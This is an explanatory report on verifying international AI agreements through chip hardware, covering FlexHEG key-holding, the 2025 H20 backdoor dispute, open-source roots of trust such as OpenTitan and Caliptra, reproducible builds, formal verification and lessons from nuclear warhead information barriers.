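Aarne and Petrie expect large states to insist on a veto. Without one, the others could approve a rule that slows down only the type of chip one country uses. But vetoes also delay new rules, which pass only when the state least worried about risk agrees that they are necessary. A voting system can also give a large state several votes. To block a rule that needs k of n votes, a state must hold n − k + 1 of them, so it needs four votes when approval takes six of nine.

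The devices also have to ensure that owners install the updates. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each firmware version expires after, say, three months, and a device running an expired version stops working. If the states cannot agree on the next version, a majority of them can extend the current one.

Changing the rules should therefore require many signatures, so that no state can impose a change alone, while keeping the chips running should require only a few, so that no state can switch off another's computing. Aarne and Petrie make a similar point about operating licences, which are signed permissions that a chip needs to run. If a licence from any one of several major states is enough, a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

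With only two states, even extending the current firmware version is awkward. If both must sign the extension, either can stop both fleets by not signing for three months. If one signature is enough, neither can stop the other, but a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old version on some of its own chips. Regular reports of each chip's firmware version would reveal most of these chips, but not one that its owner claims was lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a device that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

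### Leaving the agreement, or losing a key

If FlexHEG devices only measure, a state can withdraw simply by no longer providing certificates. Its rival notices and is free to leave too. If the devices enforce rules, the state's chips remain bound by those rules after it withdraws. It cannot rewrite the rules alone, and the most it can do is start making or buying ordinary chips, which takes long enough for others to react.

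That gives smaller states some assurance that a large one can't abandon its promises overnight, which may be a reason to prefer enforcement. But it also gives a longer head start to a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions, because its rival's chips are still obeying them. That state could make things worse by refusing to sign any further updates. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on measurement alone would probably be more stable.

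A simplified version of their model shows how much the head start matters. Suppose winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first state to leave wins 75% of the time, leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times as much as staying, before allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Staying is then the better choice if that risk is above 11%. If the rival's locked chips raise the first leaver's chance of winning to 90%, staying is better only if the risk is above 26%.

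Suppose both states signed a three-month version for the fleet of 200,000 chips on 1 February, and the Prover withdraws on 1 March. The chips keep working under the old rules until 1 May, then stop unless whoever can extend the current version does so. Stopping them would cut off all the fleet's customers, so the threat would be severe and perhaps not very believable.

A gentler option is for expired devices to fall back on a permanent minimum set of rules. Small groups of chips could run anything, while larger groups could run only models that the parties had already approved. The chips could keep serving customers but could not train a new frontier model. Aarne and Petrie consider this very difficult to build into early versions.

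Losing a key has much the same effect as withdrawing. If all states must sign a change to the rules, one lost key prevents any further changes. The other states may be able to extend the current version, but any security flaw in it would remain for as long as the chips are in use. A stolen key does less harm under this arrangement because the thief still needs all the other signatures, but it is dangerous wherever one signature is enough.

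Each state could reduce the risk by splitting its key among, say, five officials, any three of whom can sign. The agreement could also let the other states replace a lost key, but states that can replace a member's key can also expel that member. The safest version probably requires a public announcement and a long delay before the new key takes effect, so that a state that still has its key has time to object.

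No one has built a prototype for joint control of training runs by several key-holders. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and puts this one in the lowest category, "speculative". Ansari lists how to handle keys and signatories who do not respond among the open questions.

### The H20 dispute

In 2025 China and Nvidia publicly disagreed over whether such controls already existed in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export rules. The US government began requiring an export licence for the H20 in April, then told Nvidia in July that it would grant licences.

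On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain "backdoor" security risks in the H20 chip and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed American experts who, it said, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

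Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips have no kill switches either, and that building them in would help hackers. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20 over the following weeks.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. As introduced, the bill would have the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, and the government would study whether to add further security mechanisms. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025. By then the Commerce Department had also dropped the AI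 Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025 that Petrie and colleagues had counted on to create demand for secure chips.

A location check is much milder than a kill switch. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only if someone has copied the chip's secret key to another machine. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the method as achievable in the near term. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that lets customers see where their own chips are.

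If a chip stops working when it fails the check, as some proposals intend, the check becomes a means of control. China's regulator therefore had some reason to mention tracking and shutdown together. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware that would make existing chips need permission from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. So even if Nvidia is telling the truth about the H20, China could reasonably worry about a later update. China's protection is that the owner has to install the update, but an owner who never installs updates also misses security fixes.

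The two sides could not settle the argument because they had no agreed way to examine the chip and no party whose findings both would accept. If one country first imposes location checks on its exports, its rival will be more suspicious of similar equipment offered later as part of a mutual agreement. For China to accept FlexHEG, it would have to hold one of the keys from the start.

### When the owner of the building is the suspect

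Shavit's scheme, location checks and FlexHEG all rely on a secret key that the chip's owner cannot extract. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, which the manufacturer sets during production. The chip uses it for confidential computing, which protects a cloud customer's data from other software on the machine and from the company that runs the machine.

Under an international agreement, the likely attacker is the Prover, which owns the building and can take as long as it likes over a chip. According to Ansari, confidential computing is generally not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and researchers repeatedly broke Intel's earlier SGX system. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that it had used physical access to defeat the protections on current Intel and AMD server processors. The same weakness undermined the attestation of Nvidia chips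 used with those processors. A Prover with comparable skills could fake attestations to show its machines running software that they were not running.

Ansari argues that chips could still monitor themselves even though a well-equipped state can open up and alter individual ones. Altering thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors need to find only one. The right standard would be the one nuclear inspectors use, which requires that tampering leave evidence. Shavit also relies on tampering leaving evidence, arguing that most hardware attacks damage the chip.

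Random inspection works better against some threats than others. A cheater who needs 10,000 chips for a secret training run has to tamper with all of them, and 62 random inspections will probably find a tampered chip. But if the attack leaves no mark on the chip, inspecting more chips doesn't help. Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a trained model may require breaking into only one device, which random inspections would almost certainly miss. Ansari considers a flaw inserted during design or manufacture the more serious danger from states, since it would be in every chip of a production run.

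### Whether to build them

Ansari's ratings are discouraging for anyone who wants an agreement soon. Some mechanisms, such as physical inspections and export controls, are already in use. But counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and building off-switches into hardware all still require research, and a treaty would need these most. Ansari also thinks time is limited, because controls on chips are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and the research could take about as long as that lasts.

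Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried about chips that inspectors already know about than about chips that nobody has declared. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found on-chip monitoring in four and kill switches in four, but they do not expect enforcement to fail there first. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips in a known building are doing, somebody can cut the power to the building. Finding undeclared chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A secret run on 10,000 chips in an unlisted building would therefore be at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

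They assess only technical feasibility and leave out objections about sovereignty, a gap they acknowledge. A state that refuses a kill switch in its chips may also refuse to let foreigners stand beside its power supply. But the state can see who is at the power switch and send its own guards, which it cannot do with a circuit inside a chip.

Cankaya goes further and would give up on chips that both rivals can trust. Nuclear arms control offers some support for this, since specialists there spent about three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with very simple circuits. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. The guarantee processor is far simpler and therefore a more realistic candidate, but somebody still has to seal it to the AI chip so that neither side can undo the seal.

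Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG may arrive too late but argue for starting work on it anyway. Better hardware security would protect models from theft even without a treaty. Even a few trusted machines would let two states test a model together without either learning the other's secrets. And a device that a rival only partly trusts can still add to the rival's confidence when other evidence agrees.

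In a first agreement, logs from the Prover's chips would be too easy to doubt to serve as the main evidence. They would still be useful as a second record, because a cheater would have to forge them to match everything else the Verifier can see. The parties could collect logs from whichever chips can produce them and exclude any feature that lets a key held abroad stop a chip. Such an off-switch adds little where inspectors can watch a building's power being cut, and after the H20 dispute it could lead China to refuse to sign.

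Research on FlexHEG still deserves funding, mainly because some of its parts would be just as useful in equipment outside the AI chips: small processors that experts from both sides can examine, and enclosures that show when someone has opened them.

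## Using open-source hardware and software

Experts from both sides can examine a small processor only if they can see its design, and the simplest way to allow that is to publish it. Open-source projects publish the human-readable form of a program or circuit under a licence that lets anyone read, copy and change it. Rivals then don't have to agree on whom to trust with the files, and a state that joins the agreement later can read the same ones.

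People use the phrase "open source" loosely. A company may publish its monitoring program, keep the design of the chip it runs on secret, and still advertise the product as open. An agreement therefore has to specify what a device's maker must publish.

### What a maker can publish

| What the maker publishes | What a suspicious reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol: who sends which message, when and in what format | Whether the rules allow cheating or spying even when every device follows them | Whether any real device follows them |
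| The source code of the firmware and software | What the program reads, stores and sends | Whether the device runs that code, and what the hardware underneath it does |
| The logic design of the chip | Whether the circuit has functions that nobody declared, such as a secret unlocking code | The physical layout, the analogue parts, and whether the factory built this design |
| The tools that compile the code or lay out the chip | Whether a tool adds something or leaves something out | The factory's own machines and methods |

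Reviewers can find some potential leaks by reading the protocol alone. Suppose each network tap signs its hash every minute. In several common signature methods, the signer generates a new random number each time, so one message has many valid signatures. A tap designed to leak data could keep generating numbers until the last eight bits of the signature matched eight bits of a secret, which would take 256 attempts on average. Every signature would still be valid, but the tap could leak a 32-byte secret key in about half an hour. The protocol can prevent this by requiring a method that allows only one valid signature per message, such as RSA with fixed padding.

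The tools are the hardest of the four to open. Software turns the logic design into gates, places the gates and draws the wires between them, and a factory then makes the chip from those drawings. Mains (2026) reports in *CHIPS Alliance 2025* that open-source chip-design tools are under active development, but that much of the effort goes into the front end, where engineers describe and test the logic. Factories also tend to keep their design rules secret. SkyWater, an American chip manufacturer, published the rules for one of its processes with Google in 2020, but the process was about 20 years old. That process may be good enough for a simple processor that signs results, but it is probably too slow for a device that copies traffic from a fast network link.

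### Building the same file twice

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that computers run. Machine code is very hard to read, so a maker could publish harmless source code and install something else. A reproducible build lets both sides check for this. Each side compiles the published source code in its own country, on its own computers, and compares the result with the file that the maker wants to install. If the files are identical bit for bit, nobody added anything during compilation, unless both sides' compilers contain the same flaw.

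Honest builds of the same source code often differ at first. For example, if a program records when it was compiled, one side's copy might contain "14:02" and the other's "14:05", and this one-character difference gives the two files completely different hashes. To prevent such differences, the two sides can agree on a fixed date and time to insert, the exact compiler version, and the names and order of the folders. Any remaining difference then needs an explanation.

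The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, shows why it matters to compare distributed software with its public source code. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. A contributor had hidden the backdoor there after about two years of apparently helpful work. The script that activated it was in the package that users downloaded but not in the public source repository. Rebuilding the package from the repository and comparing the two would have revealed a mismatch. But such packages routinely contained extra generated files, so a mismatch alone might not have alarmed anyone.

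The compiler itself may be compromised. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in 1984 how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, and also into every new version of itself, while the compiler's source code looked clean. If both sides used that compiler, their compiled files would match and both would contain the backdoor.

David A. Wheeler developed a check called diverse double-compiling. The two sides compile the suspect compiler's source code twice, once with the suspect compiler and once with an unrelated one. The two resulting compilers will be different files, because different tools produced them, but they should behave the same way. Each side then uses one of them to compile the same source code again. The two final files should be identical, and a backdoor that came only from the suspect compiler will make them differ.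 Rivals are well placed to run this check because each can supply a compiler that the other had no part in making.

### Proving that a rule always holds

Two identical files can contain the same mistake or deliberate flaw. Reviewers look for these by reading and testing the program or circuit design, but tests cannot cover every input. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit obeys a stated rule for all inputs.

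Take a port that engineers use to read a chip's memory while they are developing it. The factory locks the port before delivery, and it must then stay locked for good. Let L be 1 when the port is locked and K be 1 when someone sends the lock command. The circuit computes the next value of L as

L′ = L or K

If L is 1, L′ is 1 whether K is 0 or 1, so a locked port stays locked at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

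Now suppose a dishonest designer adds a 64-bit input X and a secret password:

L′ = (L or K) and (X ≠ password)

Anyone who enters the password opens the port. A tester who tried a billion values of X every second would need up to 585 years to find it. A proof tool can instead search the equations for any case in which L is 1 and L′ is 0, and it will return the password almost immediately. If the designer hid the password behind a hash function, the tool could not work out the password, but it also could not prove the rule. The missing proof is reason enough to reject the design.

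The Prover's main demand is that a device reveal nothing except an agreed result, and engineers can state this in the same way. They take two copies of the circuit, give them different secret records that both deserve a "pass", and require the copies to produce identical outputs at every tick of the clock. Any difference in content or timing would let an outsider tell the records apart. The Verifier would want proof of a different rule, perhaps that every frame entering a tap contributes to the tap's hash.

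Such proofs take a lot of work. The best-known example covers seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). Its engineers reported in 2009 that they had spent about 20 person-years on roughly 8,700 lines of code. That much work is feasible for a tap or a signing device, and is a good reason to keep both simple. A proof also covers only the rules that somebody wrote down, and usually only the behaviour that the equations describe. For example, a port may be provably locked while an attacker can still work out the chip's key from its power consumption. Nor does a proof about a design establish that the manufactured chip matches it.

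### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open-source projects already publish designs for a root of trust.

OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a complete design for a small security chip. The published files include a processor, circuits for encryption and hashing, the permanent start-up code, other firmware and a large set of tests. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, hosts the project, and a steering committee of partner organisations directs it.

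Parts of a finished OpenTitan chip remain proprietary, including the permanent and rewritable memory, the sensors that detect attacks on the power supply or the clock, and the source of electrical noise that the chip uses to make random numbers. The public files contain stand-ins for these parts so that engineers can simulate the whole chip. The noise source matters most to anyone who distrusts the chip, because a manufacturer who can predict the noise may be able to guess the chip's keys, even if the published code contains nothing malicious.

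Nuvoton, a Taiwanese manufacturer, began producing OpenTitan chips in early 2025, first for Google's Chromebook laptops. Apparently nobody has publicly named an AI chip that contains OpenTitan.

Caliptra is a block that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes it as a specification, silicon logic, permanent start-up code and firmware, intended for data-centre processors, including GPUs. It gives the chip an identity, measures its firmware at start-up and produces attestations. The project began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. CHIPS Alliance, part of the Linux Foundation, now maintains the code.

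Anyone can use Caliptra's design or attend its meetings, and anyone who signs a licence agreement can contribute. Only a technical committee of the founding companies votes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists these companies as AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which are American. Major technical decisions need three-quarters of the votes, so three companies can overrule the fourth and any two can block a change. If a Chinese engineer proposes a correction, these four companies decide whether to adopt it.

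CHIPS Alliance intends manufacturers to use Caliptra's reference code without modification. If they do, one review applies to many chips, which helps a suspicious reviewer. But the specification doesn't cover how each manufacturer turns the logic into a physical chip, and the rest of the chip can remain closed. Caliptra can report a hash of a GPU's main firmware, but a reviewer who has never seen that firmware still won't know what it does.

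SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted in 2022 that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in every processor, network chip and storage controller they bought for their data centres. Mains wrote in January 2026 that many types of device were adopting it, including cloud processors, memory and storage, but did not name an AI chip. Nvidia's seat on the committee does not show that its GPUs contain Caliptra. The Verifier should therefore assume that the fleet of 200,000 chips uses a proprietary root of trust until the manufacturer documents otherwise.

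Both projects may be more useful in the monitoring devices. According to CHIPS Alliance, version 2.1 of Caliptra lets a device's owner endorse the code it runs, and control of that endorsement can pass to a new owner. Engineers might be able to adapt this so that a tap starts only if both states have signed its firmware. The same release includes a way for a storage device to prove that it has erased its data, which would reassure a Prover whose records had been stored on someone else's disks.

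### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software

Nvidia announced its optional monitoring software in December 2025 and promised to publish part of it. It has since released the software as Fleet Intelligence. The release is a useful test of how much an open component can reassure a buyer who distrusts the maker.

The open-source component is the agent, a program that customers install on their own servers. It collects readings such as power, temperature and utilisation and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia had published the agent's source code by March 2026 under the Apache licence, which allows anyone to change and redistribute it. The agent can also write its readings to a local file, so customers can see what it collects before it sends anything to Nvidia. Nvidia made the whole service generally available in May.

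A cautious buyer could confirm from the code that the agent only reads data and changes no settings. Nvidia's *Development* page explains how to compile the agent and names the compiler version, so a buyer could attempt a reproducible build. The download page provides checksums, which let a customer check that they received the file Nvidia posted, but not that the file came from the published source.

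Much of the rest is closed. Nvidia describes the GPU-management software beneath the agent as open source, yet the installation instructions require a package with "proprietary" in its name. The firmware on the GPU is also secret. To check a chip's integrity, the agent collects signed firmware measurements from the GPU and sends them to another Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia supplies and returns "pass" or "fail". Nvidia also makes the chip and holds its root of trust.

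The open-source release does not cover the GPU firmware, which is where a Chinese buyer who feared a kill switch would look for one. The software would not satisfy a Verifier either, because whoever controls the server can edit the open-source agent to report 20% utilisation when the true figure is 90%. The chip signs only the firmware measurements, which don't show what the chip computed.

The agent remained open, but its terms of use changed within a year. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*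 says the purpose is to confirm the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. By then the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about half the number in the example fleet.

There is no public evidence that Chinese buyers or officials accepted Nvidia's software, and the H20 dispute had given them reason to be wary. Geo News' *New Nvidia software to help trace AI chips' location* reported in December 2025, without giving a source, that Chinese officials had warned Nvidia against tracking features. Nearly a year later, Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* quoted the foreign ministry's objections to American export controls but did not mention the software.

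China had little chance to accept or reject the full system. The system's integrity check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, whereas the H20 and H200, which the US government had cleared for sale to China, belong to the older Hopper generation. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how China would receive a fully open design over which it had equal control. But it suggests that an agreement should specify a device's permitted uses as well as its code, because an open licence did not stop Nvidia from making an optional service compulsory.

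### Objections to openness

Publishing a design helps attackers search for flaws and build an accurate replica to practise on. Cryptographers usually answer with Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The rule suits an agreement between states particularly well because a state can probably obtain a secret design anyway. Shavit requires a monitoring system to withstand government hackers who may attack the supply chain, and the Prover will have the Verifier's devices in its own buildings, where it could examine them. Keeping the design secret would mostly prevent independent experts from finding and reporting flaws.

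Kerckhoffs's rule is less reassuring once someone finds a flaw in a device already in use. Engineers can update most firmware, but not start-up code that the factory has fixed in the silicon. The parties should publish that code long before manufacture, and agree how long to keep a newly discovered flaw confidential while they repair it.

The sceptics have a stronger point when they say that hardly anyone reads published code. The XZ backdoor reached users although its main components were public, and Freund found it because a login was slow. Volunteers have little reason to read the firmware of a network tap, but governments do, and they can pay for the work. If each side's team independently finds 80% of the serious flaws, together they will miss only 4%. In practice they will miss more, because both teams will overlook some of the same subtle flaws. Outside firms can also help. Caspia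 Technologies (2026) audited the security of Caliptra, for example, although it announced some of the results in a press release for its own verification product.

A government team that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret, because the Verifier could use it to spy and the Prover could use it to cheat. A reciprocal agreement weakens this temptation, because the same flawed device is in the finder's own data centres. The temptation is weaker still if the agreement rewards teams for reporting flaws and treats concealing them as a violation.

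It is fair to say that American companies dominate Caliptra's committee. The open licence would let a treaty body copy the code at an agreed version, record its hash, and accept later changes only when both states sign them. The American companies could then change their own version without affecting the treaty's. But the treaty body would have to find its own engineers to repair flaws, and its version would gradually diverge from the one that the rest of the industry tests. China could supply some of the engineers, since Chinese institutes and companies also design chips for RISC-V, the open instruction set used by the processors in OpenTitan and Caliptra.

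Export rules are a more practical threat. American controls generally exempt technology that is already public, but not private engineering help or commercial design tools. In May 2025 the US government required the leading suppliers of chip-design software to obtain licences for sales to China, then lifted the requirement in July. Sanctions can also affect open projects. In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. The RISC-V foundation had already moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members feared American trade restrictions, but such a move doesn't free American participants from American law. The two governments would do better to write an exemption into the agreement that covers the code, the tools and the people who work on verification devices.

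### What should be open

If either party relies on a component to report accurately or protect confidential information, that party should be able to inspect the component's design or source code. The parties can keep information secret if revealing it would help someone cheat or spy.

| Component | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol and the format of every message | Everyone | Both sides must be able to look for hidden channels |
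| Source code and logic design of taps and signing devices | Everyone | The Verifier relies on their measurements, and the Prover on their discretion |
| Compiler, build settings and proofs | Everyone | Each side must be able to repeat the build and check the proofs |
| Physical layout and the factory's files | Experts from both sides | Inspectors need them for comparison with a real chip, but the factory may forbid publication |
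| Firmware and design of the AI chips | May stay secret | The manufacturer is unlikely to publish them, so no essential check should depend on them |
| Signing keys | Only the device or official that uses them | Anyone with a copy can forge results |
| The numbers that select the sample | Nobody until both sides have committed to theirs | A Prover that knew the sample could prepare those records |
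| The Prover's models, data and software | The Prover | Protecting them is the purpose of the design |
| The Verifier's screening tests | The Verifier, with a hash for the Prover | A Prover that knew the tests could adjust a forbidden run until it passed |

If a component must stay closed, the parties can sometimes compensate by giving inspectors physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that data centre inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Inspectors who can count chips and trace cables have less need to read the chips' firmware.

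The screening tests are the most awkward item on the list because the Verifier could use them to spy. It could disguise a check for whether the records mention a certain submarine as a test for forbidden training, with "fail" meaning yes. The Verifier should therefore hand over a hash of each test before the sample is known, so that it cannot write new questions to suit the records. After a year, the two sides could draw one test in ten at random and open it to the Prover's experts. If the Verifier had hidden 20 spying questions among its tests, this would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one. A single spying question would have a 10% chance of exposure, which would deter a covert adversary only if the harm to it from being caught were more than ten times the value of the answer.

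## Checking that a delivered device matches its design

Neither side can learn from a published design whether the factory followed it. Suppose the Verifier builds 1,000 network taps for the fleet of 200,000 chips and ships them to the Prover, which keeps them in a laboratory for a month to look for hidden transmitters. The Prover finds none and offers to install the taps. By then the Verifier can't be sure they are unaltered, because a month is long enough for the Prover to replace a chip in each one with a lookalike that reports false hashes. If the Verifier takes the taps back to check them, the Prover will have the same doubt when they return, since whichever side last had a device to itself could have altered it.

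Authentication is the Verifier's check that a device measures and reports truthfully. Certification is the Prover's check that the device is safe to admit and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) asks for both at once, so that the Verifier can be sure the displayed result is authentic and the Prover can be sure the equipment doesn't accidentally disclose anything sensitive. The two checks conflict because either party could satisfy itself by taking the device away, opening it and keeping it, but the other would then refuse to rely on it.

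The conflict gets worse once the device has been used. Its memory may hold traces of the secrets it handled, so the Prover won't let it leave the building. But the Verifier most wants to examine that device, because it produced the result.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem for warheads since the late 1980s. An inspector would have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning its design. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, past treaties between Washington and Moscow dealt mainly with missiles and bombers, partly because nobody knew how to verify the dismantling of warheads without revealing how they were designed. A radiation detector can recognise plutonium and uranium through the container wall because they emit gamma rays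 at characteristic energies, but its full readings would also help a rival work out how the weapon is built.

The laboratories' answer was the information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. People in this field usually call the Prover the "host" and the Verifier the "inspector".

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two kinds of barrier. An attribute system checks whether an item has certain properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. A template system compares the item with a recording of one that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps a warhead that inspectors picked at random from a missile. The template is secret, and somebody has to store it. An attribute system needs no template, but it will pass a fake that has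 all the agreed properties.

Kütt and Glaser reviewed about thirty years of prototypes and concluded that none had satisfied both the host, who must be willing to let the device measure a secret item, and the inspector, who must trust the result. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* likewise later reported that decades of research had still not produced a fully formulated protocol.

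### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched the Trilateral Initiative to develop a way of inspecting material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes (IAEA, 2001). Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA's office for the project, reports that the three parties considered every measurement method they could think of and concluded that each one could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

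They settled on an attribute system, in which a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector sit inside an enclosure that blocks signals in both directions. The electronics compare each reading with an unclassified reference value and show the inspector only whether the reading is above or below that value. A "security watchdog" disables the system if anybody opens the enclosure.

American researchers built a version that measured six attributes. Kütt and Glaser report that it needed five computers, four to collect detector data and a fifth to combine the results, and that it ran on ordinary Intel processors with commercial operating systems. In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated it to Russian visitors at Los Alamos on a real weapon component. The demonstration worked as intended, but a sceptical visitor cannot learn from such a demonstration what else is in the five computers.

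The IAEA would be inspecting a country's material with equipment that the country itself had built, checked and certified as secure against espionage. Shea wrote that the agency could not use its normal authentication methods under these limits, and called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task".

The parties planned one useful test, using some plutonium samples that should pass every attribute check and others that should fail. If the machine passed a sample that should fail, the inspectors would know something was wrong. However, the host's security officials would have to certify the samples too, and a machine with a hidden switch could give correct results for the samples and false ones for the warheads. Contracts for the first complete plutonium system were still under negotiation in late 2001. The initiative ended the following year, after political interest had faded, and the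 agency never inspected any material under it.

### Britain and Norway design a device together

Britain and Norway took a different approach in 2007 and designed the device together. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) says that no nuclear-armed state had previously worked on this with a state without nuclear weapons. Each country built one copy from the joint design. A germanium detector sent its readings to a battery-powered box, which turned on a green light if the declared material was present and a red light if not, then deleted the data. The two countries used radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium for safety and secrecy.

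Britain and Norway tested both copies in Norway in June 2009, during an exercise lasting several days in which inspectors followed the dismantling of an imaginary bomb. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. The host supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The host also supplied the seals, so the inspectors added their own mark by gluing glitter to each one. They photographed the random pattern and later checked it by flicking between that photograph and a new one.

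The barrier gave a green light all four times, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, which let some of them take measurements unsupervised. The host also noticed several moments when it could have diverted material.

Both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, although they had only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment. Their confidence must have come largely from how well they got on. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) later warned about this, distinguishing trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to notice cheating. Friendly contact builds trust, which can easily be mistaken for that confidence. Rivals would start with much less goodwill, and the procedure would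 have to work without it.

A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, came closer to those conditions. Norway inspected, and the organisers told the host to put security first. The host gave the inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how its containers were made. Without those details, the inspectors could not judge how easily someone might defeat the seals or fool the detector, and they left without a workable measurement plan.

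An AI agreement could copy the modular design of the 2009 device, which let an inspector ask the host to replace any module before use and then take the removed module away to examine it. Suppose the host brings two processing modules, and the inspector picks one at random to go into the machine and takes the other away. If the host altered both, the inspector is certain to receive an altered one. If the host altered only one, it has a 50% chance of escaping detection, which falls to 1 in 16 over four measurements, provided that the inspector's laboratory can recognise an altered module.

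According to Norway and the United Kingdom, inspectors could examine every module after use except the one that processed the data. Tampering would matter most in that module, and the host had the most reason to keep it, so the choice of which modules to examine has to be made before the measurement.

In autumn 2012, Norway and the United Kingdom tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They used samples of several hundred grams to see whether it could tell if the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed value. They then made the calculation more accurate and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples. They also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is close to what the processor executes, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. They still called the result a research tool that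 would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

It also could not establish that the first object presented was a bomb. Specialists call this the initialization problem. A network tap has a similar weakness, because even if it reports accurately on the cable it is connected to, it cannot show that this is the right cable.

Later designers tried dividing responsibility for the device's parts. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, a "red" side handles the secret measurement and passes a harmless result to a "black" side, which communicates with the user. The host provides the red hardware but not its firmware, so neither party controls the whole device. The inspector still has to trust that the host's hardware runs the firmware correctly.

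### A measuring device from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser blamed the long deadlock on distrust of modern electronics, and built an information barrier based on an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole chip and rebuilt it transistor by transistor, so it may be the best understood processor.

They argue that the chip can be trusted because it is too limited to leave much room for a hidden program, and because a saboteur in the 1970s could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device designed forty years later.

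When a gamma ray strikes the detector, a plug-in card converts the pulse into a number that depends on the ray's energy. The computer collects 262,144 pulses, sorts them into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with a template:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of pulses measured in band i and Tᵢ is the number in the template. If the template has 10,000 pulses in a band and the new item gives 10,300, that band adds 300² / 10,000 = 9 to the score. Random variation should add about 1 per band, so a genuine item should score near 12 and a fake should score much higher.

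For the test, Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to make the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two groups' scores were clearly separate. At the count rate they expect in a real inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes. The program is only about 4,000 bytes long, so a reviewer could read every instruction.

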